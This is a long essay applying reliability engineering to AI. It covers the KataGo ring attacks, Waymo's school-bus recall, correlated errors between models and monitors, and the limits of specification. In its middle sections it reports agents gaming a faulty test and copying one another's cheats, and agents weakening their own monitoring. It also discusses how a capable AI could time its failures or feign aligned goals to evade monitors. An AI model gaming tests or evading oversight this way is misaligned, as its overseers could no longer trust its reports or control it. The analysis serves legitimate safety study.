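Engineers call this process *reliability growth*. People use a system, a fault causes a failure, someone repairs the fault, and the failure rate falls. The reactor's corrective-action loop works this way, and so did fly-fix-fly in aviation.

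Two programs could each fail once in 1,000 uses but have very different numbers of faults. The first might have 10 faults that each cause a failure once in 10,000 uses, and the second 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses. Fixing ten faults would eliminate the first program's failures but reduce the second's by only 0.01 per cent.

It also takes far more use to find the rare faults. If a fault causes a failure with probability *p* in each use, the chance that nobody has run into it after *n* uses is about e^(−*np*). If programmers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after *n* uses is a sum over all the original faults:

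rate = Σ p·e^(−np)

| Uses so far | Program with 10 faults | Program with 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 1,001 |
| 100 million | Practically zero | 1 in 2,700 |

By the last row, programmers would have made about 63,000 repairs to the program that began with 100,000 faults, and it would still fail more than a third as often as it did at the start.

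Real programs contain both frequent and rare faults. In a 1984 study of faults that customers had run into in IBM's large software products, Edward Adams found that about a third were so rare that a single installation would meet each one only about once in 5,000 years. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which customers found early in a product's life. For most faults found later, Adams thought a typical customer would do better to install a fix only after the fault caused trouble, partly because fixes introduced new faults.

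With such a mixture, the failure rate falls quickly and then almost stops falling. If a program has 5 faults that each cause a failure once in 10,000 uses and 50,000 that each cause one once in 100 million, the first five repairs can lower its failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the next thousand barely lower it further. The remaining rate may be good enough for a program that a customer can restart after a crash, but it's a more serious problem if a failure means a car hits someone.

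### Rare situations on the road

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, warned that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make the cars safe enough if most of the danger comes from a huge number of situations that are each very rare. Engineers would fix one surprise after another while the total risk stayed nearly the same.

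Many of these situations consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination. Koopman gives the example, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination. New situations also keep appearing because roads, clothes and local habits change.

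Koopman accepts that companies need to catch only enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. But he doesn't measure how the risk is spread, and his definition of an edge case makes the claim hard to test. He counts any mistake by a car without an equipment defect, so even common situations qualify if the training data didn't cover them well.

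Waymo's record is the best evidence against a low ceiling on safety. Although its cars still meet rare situations, they have a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers in the cities they serve. Koopman would reply that the cars don't do this alone, since they call remote staff when they are unsure. He considers robotaxis unviable for general use without such help.

### What counts as a repair

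Pan and colleagues apply reliability growth to AI by counting retraining, a revised policy or a tighter check on an agent's actions as a repair. If a system changes its own settings, they want engineers to treat each change it keeps as a repair, give it its own version number and test the system again.

To stop the maintenance assistant from citing withdrawn procedures, developers could retrain the model on more examples of withdrawn documents or add an instruction never to cite one. They could also leave the model alone and have a conventional program check every citation against the plant's register.

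Only that check has an exact scope. It stops every withdrawn procedure that the register lists, just as changing one line repaired the averaging function for every input. Nobody can tell from a retrained model how many failure states the new examples removed, because the model may have learned to avoid withdrawn procedures in general or only those that look like the examples.

A repair can also disturb something that worked. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, sums up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". The weight a model learns to give each input depends on all the others. If engineers improve a car's laser sensor and retrain the detector, the detector may rely less on the camera everywhere, including where the camera was more reliable.

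Sculley and colleagues also warned against leaving a faulty model in place and training a second one to correct its output. This is like adding two degrees to the reading of a thermometer that always reads two degrees low. If someone later repairs the thermometer, the corrected reading will be two degrees too high. Improving the first model can likewise make the whole system worse, so the team may decide not to improve it.

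An average score can hide new mistakes introduced by retraining. Suppose a detector makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures, and 80 after retraining. Retraining may have fixed 20 mistakes and added none, or fixed 60 and added 40. Developers can tell which by comparing the two versions picture by picture, but only for pictures they have. Training can also cause damage outside the area it targets, as when training language models on insecure code changed how they answered questions about other subjects.

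### Repairing a Go program

The most thorough test of case-by-case repair comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023, researchers trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

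This should be an easy fault to repair. People can explain it to a beginner, the rules of Go are exact, and every game produces a clear result. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo normally learns by playing against itself. Its developer started a small share of these practice games, less than 1 per cent, from positions that showed the ring attack.
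- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds.
- They built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause.

The practice positions worked against the original attacker, which no longer won any games. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the repaired program, its win rate rose again, to 92 per cent. The extra training took only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before a move, and 64 are enough for it to beat any human.

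| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
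| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, FAR.AI. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training in February 2024, but another ring attacker still beat the May version in more than half of their games.

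The repairs did help. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 per cent when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. New repairs also did not undo old ones in this experiment, contrary to what Sculley's warning might suggest. With at least a modest amount of search, each version usually beat all the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games against them.

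Each repair covered very little. Nearly all the successful attackers used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. A person sees these variations as one trick and answers them all in the same way. For the network they were separate faults, so what an FMEA team would enter as one failure mode behaved like the program with 100,000 faults. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page by the group, contrasts this with an earlier exploit in which KataGo passed its turn too soon. A fixed rule about when KataGo may pass was enough to stop the earlier exploit.

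One attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The mistake is odd because KataGo was trained under this rule, and nobody is likely to have listed it in advance.

These win rates are a poor guide to results against ordinary opponents, who hardly ever build such rings. The formula for reliability growth assumes that each fault has a fixed probability of causing a failure. An attacker who finds one remaining fault can use it in every game, which raises that probability from almost nothing to nearly 1. Case-by-case repair is therefore much weaker protection for a chatbot that people are trying to misuse than for a car in the rain. Tseng and colleagues still think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because training against any fixed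 attack took little computing. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence during the nine rounds.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. The company explained the cause in a recall notice it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

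The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus to clear the road. Changing one part of the software disturbed another, but this can also happen between hand-written modules, as it did on the Mars Climate Orbiter.

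Waymo's response followed the engineering method closely. Waymo found the first case through its monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers had identified the cause by October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and declined to suspend service in school districts.

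The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count violations. The Washington Times' *Waymo recalling software self driving cars amid federal probe* reports 19 violations in that school year by 20 November, five of them after Waymo had told the district about the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by the middle of January. That makes 14 in the roughly three months before the district heard about the fix, and 10 in the roughly two months after, which included the winter holidays. These counts are small, and nobody has published how many school buses the cars met, but the counts don't show a clear improvement.

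At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. In a fault tree, "car passes a stopped school bus" would sit above an OR gate, meaning that any one of the branches below could cause it, and the November update had addressed only one branch.

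Atlanta's schools had also recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of them happened before the August release, the new predictions can't have caused those either. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from the same month that a school district had tried and failed to help train the cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behaviour is hard to train away if one large network handles everything from the sensors to the steering.

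NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, because most of the incidents it identified came after the update. Even if the update had reduced the rate of incidents, most could still have come after it, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months when Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed before the new inquiry. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA has not disclosed the total, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

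School buses are on the road every school day, so encountering one is common, unlike the endless supply of rare situations Koopman describes. The company found a cause and repaired it promptly, but still had failures of the same kind for months.

### Has anyone made reliable software this way?

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that fixing problems as they arise can never deal with a long tail of rare ones. Its example is a fire insurer that pays about 5 million dollars in claims once a year and 25 million once a decade, with ever larger claims at longer intervals. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Within a few decades the 5 million and 25 million dollar fires have nearly disappeared, but the company can still go bankrupt because the largest fires were always the main danger.

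Commenters objected that an insurer's losses can't exceed the total value of what it insures. The essay's other example, a self-driving car, doesn't depend on unlimited losses. The car has 100 subsystems, and some problems arise only when a particular six of them interact. The essay puts the number of possible combinations at 100^6, or a trillion, but this counts each set of six many times in different orders. The correct number is about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to repair one by one.

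A more damaging objection is that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. One commenter pointed out that real self-driving cars seem to make much simpler mistakes, such as confusing a woman holding a bicycle with a woman riding one. The essay supposes that 30 per cent of the remaining problems might involve six subsystems, but in the web server that Kuhn and colleagues studied, almost 90 per cent of the failures involved three conditions or fewer. Nobody has established a comparable figure for learned systems.

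Another participant asked how often people had made highly reliable, complex software by starting with a buggy program and fixing problems until no more appeared. The participant guessed "basically never", because making such software also takes thorough test coverage, formal specifications, proofs, and tests designed to break the system. Someone replied that the big technology companies work this way and produce enormous value. The answer was that their software is full of bugs, and that these companies would not have survived if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody.

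Both sides are right, but about different levels of reliability. As one commenter put it, a product becomes worth using once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which varies by use. Repairs alone can get an office program below its threshold. Butler and Finelli found that running a flight program until the last important bug appeared would take tens of thousands of years, so repairs alone can't show that flight software is below its threshold. The seL4 developers reached a high standard by proving their code correct instead of waiting for it to fail.

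Aviation's fly-fix-fly approach is the strongest precedent for fixing known failures one at a time. But Koopman says airliners would never have become so safe if engineers had learned only from crashes, and that independent checks and industry standards were essential. The lessons of old crashes also stayed useful because aircraft designs changed slowly, but a model that developers retrain every month lacks that stability.

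### Ranking by harm

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that they don't need to remove most of the failures if they can remove most of the harm. Suppose a car's software has one severe failure mode that occurs once in a million trips and does 5 million dollars' worth of harm on average, which comes to 5 dollars per trip. It also has 100,000 minor failure modes, each of which occurs once in 100 million trips and does 1,000 dollars' worth of harm, which together come to 1 dollar per trip. Repairing the severe one prevents only about one in a thousand failures, but it removes five-sixths of the expected harm.

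The severity column of an FMEA serves this purpose, and it works for a learned system as well as for a reactor. But it works only if a few failure modes cause most of the harm and the team knows about them. If each of the 100,000 rare failures did 100,000 dollars of harm, they would add up to 100 dollars per trip, and fixing the severe failure would remove less than 5 per cent of the total.

Engineers can tell whether a program has few faults or many from a fairly small number of failures, if they log the failures before making any repairs. In the program with 10 faults, at least 10 of the first 20 failures must have the same cause as an earlier one. In the program with 100,000 faults, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that all 20 have different causes. Either program would produce 20 failures in about 20,000 uses.

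Real systems fall in between, and a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking can be used to estimate where. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If a company has logged 200 failures and 150 of them are the only one of their kind, about three-quarters of its future failures will be of new kinds. If only 10 of the 200 are, the kinds already on its list will account for about 95 per cent of future failures.

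The result depends on what counts as one kind of failure. The safest rule is to group two failures only if the same repair stops both, and to check this on new variants. By that rule, the ring attacks on KataGo were many kinds, and the remote-assistant incident in Austin was a different kind from those that the August software release caused. For the school buses, NHTSA would need to know how many buses the cars met before and after the update, and what caused each violation. A lower violation rate with new causes would mean that the repair worked but other faults remained, while an unchanged rate with the old cause would mean that the repair had failed.

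Such counts are much less informative about very rare, severe failures. A log of 200 minor collisions, nearly all of familiar kinds, can't rule out a failure that happens once in 100 million trips and kills several people.

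## Do backups and monitors fail independently of the model?

Repairs cover only failures that somebody has already seen, so engineers also add barriers, such as the reactor's relief valve, to limit the harm from unexpected failures. These barriers can make a system far more dependable than any of its parts, as long as they don't fail at the same time as the parts they guard.

### Voting, watchdogs and simple checkers

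Engineers often have three computers do the same calculation and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each computer is wrong once in 100 calculations and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in only about one in 3,400 calculations. Running one model three times gives less protection, because its systematic mistakes recur on every run.

A *watchdog* is a small device that restarts a computer if the main program fails to send it a signal at short intervals. It catches a frozen program, but it misses the error when a pedestrian detector reports an empty road while someone is crossing, because the detector still sends its signals on time.

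A checker examines the results themselves. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items on a list but can't add, delete or change any. A short verified program then checks the order in one pass. If the list is out of order or late, the system uses the slow program instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

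Engineers often can't tell whether a flight controller has given the right command, but they can calculate whether a simpler controller could recover the aircraft after that command, and switch to the simpler one if it couldn't. The Boeing 777 has a complex controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The backup in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, is even simpler. It is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

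Sha requires that faults in the complex part of this design cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs in time.

### When the checker can be conventional code

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second. The brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, and they take half a second to respond. The car then needs this much room to stop:

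20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

A few lines of conventional code can brake a car whenever a distance sensor reports a solid object less than 35 metres ahead. Engineers can add a small margin and prove that the car will stop before any stationary object the sensor reports in time, whatever the learned controller does. The proof assumes that the brakes and the sensor work.

The backup doesn't have to be conventional either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the proof of the backup controller with checks made while the system runs. Simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof was possible because "do not collide" is an exact rule about positions.

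An exact rule covers only the conditions it specifies. For example, a car that follows a rule to stop for every obstacle may never reach its destination, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) separately checks whether the whole journey is feasible.

The rule also fails if the distance comes from the pedestrian detector and the detector misses someone. Measuring the distance with a separate laser sensor avoids this shared failure, but the car will then also brake for a drifting plastic bag. To brake for a child and ignore the bag, the checker has to recognise objects, so it needs a learned model of its own.

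*Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, by Serban, gives an example that falls between these two cases. A drone at high altitude can't encounter birds, so a conventional program can read the altimeter and reject any report of a bird. This kind of check doesn't work for most other objects. Serban adds that only neural networks recognise objects well, and that algorithms built the same way have the same weaknesses. A second network may therefore miss the pedestrian too.

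### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Two barriers that each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000 if they are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both:

shared cause: 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.001

separate causes: (9/10 × 1/100)² = 0.000081

total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

The system now fails about eleven times as often as the simple multiplication predicts. If the shared cause disables every barrier, adding a third one hardly helps.

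| Number of barriers | All failures independent | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Halving the shared portion lowers the chance that both barriers fail to about 1 in 1,700, which is lower than adding the third barrier would achieve. Engineers therefore search for common causes of failure as well as adding barriers. Even hardware has common causes. In the 1980s, an aircraft crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three copies of a component.

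### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

That crash is an example from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The Airbus A310 already used two such programs for its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much.

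Knight and Leveson had a total of 27 students from two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a separate, carefully checked program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so a common teacher doesn't explain the shared failures.

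Some mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Programmers who work separately may still make mistakes in the same places because the problem is harder there.

Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Their original conclusion was fairly narrow: they had tested one small application, and they wrote that several versions might still be worth having, though less reliable than independence would predict.

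*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
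| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |

Many agents made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different languages or different agents did not stop the mistakes from overlapping.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, the worst program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and leaving it out would have lowered their average to about 173 without any voting. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

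*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of 224 programming problems and twelve models, and also found that voting helps less than it would if programs failed independently. Voting among three programs gave 43 per cent of the improvement expected under independence, and less than 30 per cent if one model had written all three. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent. Using different models mattered much more than using different languages or prompts.

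### Do different language models give the same wrong answer?

Many developers use one company's model to check another's, hoping that the two have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

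In one collection of test results, covering 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than their separate scores suggest.

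When three models vote, two that give the same wrong answer will outvote a correct third. If their wrong answers differ, no answer has a majority, and the system can stop and ask a person. Shared errors also affect judging, because a model that grades other models' answers against its own will accept a wrong answer it shares. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

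The figures don't show how often both models fail, which the calculation for two barriers requires. Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Some of the answers counted as shared errors are also correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had picked the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

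Forecasts avoid the problem of a bad answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Other research usually puts the correlation for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. If the errors vary equally, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

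### Agents that copy a cheat

Programs written separately share mistakes because the problem or the training is the same. Agents that work together can also pick up behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task the agent couldn't complete as specified.

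When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Because these teams formed their own records, the difference may have arisen because some problems invited more cheating. Vaid ruled this out in later experiments by planting the record. One accepted cheat in it raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for the main model and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1.

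An engineer who measured each agent alone and multiplied the rates would badly underestimate how often several cheat at once.

Vaid also tested a reviewer that screened the submissions. It ran the same model as the workers but approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can evidently recognise a violation that it would commit itself, as Claude Mythos 5 often did when AISI asked it about the attack. A monitor that shares a model with the workers therefore doesn't always fail when they do. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other workers from copying them.

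The spread of cheating has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, especially before the system had accepted anything. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the effect disappeared. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and a teammate's cheat gave agents a working method as well as apparent permission.

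Such spreading is harder to measure in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so nobody knows how much the board contributed to their behaviour.

### The "Godzilla Strategies" exchange

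*Godzilla Strategies*, a 2022 LessWrong post, compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. It argues that such plans are brittle. People want an AI overseer because "we can't notice the relevant problems without it", so they will not notice when the overseer fails either.

A systems engineer answered that the argument would also rule out the widespread use of computers to oversee other computers. Memory chips correct flipped bits, networks resend lost data, and storage systems survive the constant failure of their disks. Engineers let a complicated program plan a route and a readable one check it, and they put a tiny processor on the power line to switch everything off. He calculated that if the system fails only when one AI fails and a second misses the failure, its failure rate is the product of the two rates. He added that a checker with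 a narrow task can be far more reliable than the system it checks.

He added that the two probabilities can be related but don't have to be. A second engineer, from a data storage company, argued that an overseer can help even if its failures aren't independent of the other AI's. If the only signal it can send is one that shuts the other AI down, people gain when it catches even a few failures, and a missed failure leaves them no worse off than having no overseer, apart from the cost and the risk of overconfidence.

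Another participant replied that redundancy works because hardware fails at random and mostly independently. A *checksum*, for example, is a number that a computer calculates from a message so that the receiver can check for damage. A 16-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 65,536 times, but someone who alters the message on purpose can recalculate the checksum so that the alteration is never detected. A capable AI with aims of its own would behave more like that person than like a failing disk. It would cause failures to coincide that would almost never do so by chance, and preventing this is a security problem rather than a reliability problem.

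Security engineers protect against altered messages with digital signatures, which nobody can forge without a secret key. The post's author doubted that anything comparable exists for AI. AI oversight has no well-tested mathematical theory like the one behind error correction. He also expected many learned monitors to fail together when the monitored system began reasoning in a new way. But he objected mainly to plans that use AI oversight as the primary protection, so the second engineer's shutdown signal could still serve as an additional safeguard.

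### Which premise can evidence reach?

Engineers need the overseer to catch a useful share of the model's failures, and researchers can measure that share by testing the two together. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 trials without a joint failure would support a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the two failed independently, far fewer trials would be enough, because about 300 trials of each without a failure would support a rate below 1 in 100 for each, and the two rates multiply to 1 in 10,000. The studies of programs and language models show that engineers should not assume independence, but also that partly dependent checks still help.

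Assuming independence to save testing is most tempting when failure rates are very low, but nobody can test the assumption at those rates. If two barriers each fail once in 100,000 times, it would take 30 billion trials to support the product of their rates, one joint failure in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

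Evidence can settle only part of the security argument. The attacks on KataGo showed that opponents can steer a learned system into rare failures. Agents have also interfered with their own safeguards, as when OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring in two cases. A monitor that the monitored system can switch off breaks Sha's first condition, whatever the agent's reasons. But no number of clean trials can establish that a more capable system would not deliberately time its failures, because a system that recognises tests could pass all of them.

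So how much risk reduction we should credit to a barrier depends on why it works. The 35-metre rule works against both random and deliberate failures, provided that the controller can't alter the code, the sensor or the brakes. If a learned monitor catches 99 per cent of ordinary failures, we can't assume that it will catch the same share of deliberate ones.

### Alignment techniques with shared failure conditions

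AI companies often describe their safety work as *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection, so that if some fail, another should still hold. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this depends heavily on the layers failing independently, since ten layers that always fail together protect no better than one.

One paper compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend against seven conditions that might defeat them, including sudden jumps in ability, systems that pretend to share human goals, collusion between AI systems, and emergent misalignment.

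Three techniques fit easily into current training: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that an AI rates highly, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all three, so a company that uses all of them has fewer separate layers than it appears to have. They see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal representations. In their table, the only condition that clearly defeats both is a model generalising from its training in dangerous ways, which threatens six of the seven techniques overall.

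These entries are judgements, not measurements, and some are doubtful. For example, one technique has a person repeatedly split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs. The text says these AIs may deceive or collude, but the table marks the technique as safe from both. Researchers could test some entries directly, for instance by training models with each technique, fine-tuning them on insecure code and comparing how many of their answers become misaligned. Testing for a model that pretends to share human goals is much harder, because the model would also pretend during the test.

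## Do the methods apply to general-purpose agents without a complete specification?

Engineers can't list a system's failures until somebody has decided what the system is supposed to do. That was easy for the reactor. It is harder for the pedestrian detector, though people can at least look at a picture and agree on the right answer. It is harder again for general-purpose agents, because a user may give one a goal such as "increase our sales" and leave it to work out what to do.

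### Achiam's proposal and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes clever people have ever made. In 2022 he urged the field to write a proper specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

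The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied to both posts. He had worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert in such work, but describes what his colleagues needed:

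- They knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered.
- They knew the conditions it would face, including vibration, heat and deliberate attack.
- They had models that predicted the performance of the whole device from its parts, including what would happen if a part failed.
- They compared those models with measurements from many tests, because a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked.
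- They checked every step of construction, in an organisation that investigated faults and near misses.

A sensor easily meets the first condition, because it only has to report a quantity at fixed intervals with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. Byrnes contrasts it with an AI hired to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. Such an AI meets none of the conditions. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it could think of things its owners had not, in a world that might have changed a great deal since anyone tested it.

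Byrnes still thinks that developers will have to meet them. His colleagues could test their sensor for heat and radiation, but it had to work on its first pass through the Sun's atmosphere. He argues that AI developers will likewise get no second try if their systems get an opportunity to take power irreversibly and use it badly. He suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how anyone would write it or test against it.

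The company founder is an extreme example. Many agents have much narrower jobs, such as changing an airline booking, and someone can write down most of what counts as success in those jobs.

### Prohibitions and gradual tests

One objection is that people need to specify only what the agent must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an agent that obeys the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. For an agent that obeys the spirit, he argues, a 300-page list is no better than the single rule "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to build an agent that reliably obeys either.

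This is a good argument against relying on a long list to control an agent, but examiners can also use a written prohibition to decide what counts as a failure. Two examiners may disagree about whether an agent did something bad by reading a manager's email, but they will agree if a rule forbids it. Some prohibitions also work whether or not the agent obeys them. If a bank refuses all payments above a daily total, the agent can't exceed that total, however it interprets its instructions.

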